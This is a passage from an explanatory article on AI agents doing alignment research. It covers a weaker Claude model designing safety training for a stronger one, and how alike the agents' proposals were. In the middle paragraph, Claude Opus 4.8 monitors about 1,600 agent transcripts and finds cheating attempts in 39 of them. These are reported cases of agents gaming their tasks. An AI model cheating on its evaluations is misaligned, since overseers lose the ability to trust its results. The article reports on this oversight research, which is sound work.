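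Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 fix faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. A Claude model has therefore already designed safety training for a stronger successor, which is the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues. People could still check the work because it had a score, but Anthropic acknowledges that the tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use.

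The agents' ideas were also rather alike. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique. In the April experiment, agents without different starting points quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. This suggests that a hundred agents' papers may contain far fewer than a hundred independent attempts, though having similar ideas isn't the same as sharing mistakes. The checking wasn't fully independent either. Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the model caught most of the attempts, since its own attempts to misbehave still tend to show in its written reasoning.

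Anthropic published the full August report on its own Alignment Science blog and released the code for both projects so that others can repeat them. The LessWrong moderator had predicted that AI companies wouldn't need approval from a forum or journal to reach readers, and Anthropic didn't.

Smaller agent-run studies appear on LessWrong. *Florian Dietz's Shortform* describes one that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly carried out. Dietz had the idea, chose the direction and critically reviewed the work. Claude reduced the idea to an experiment with four conditions, designed the procedure and wrote the code.
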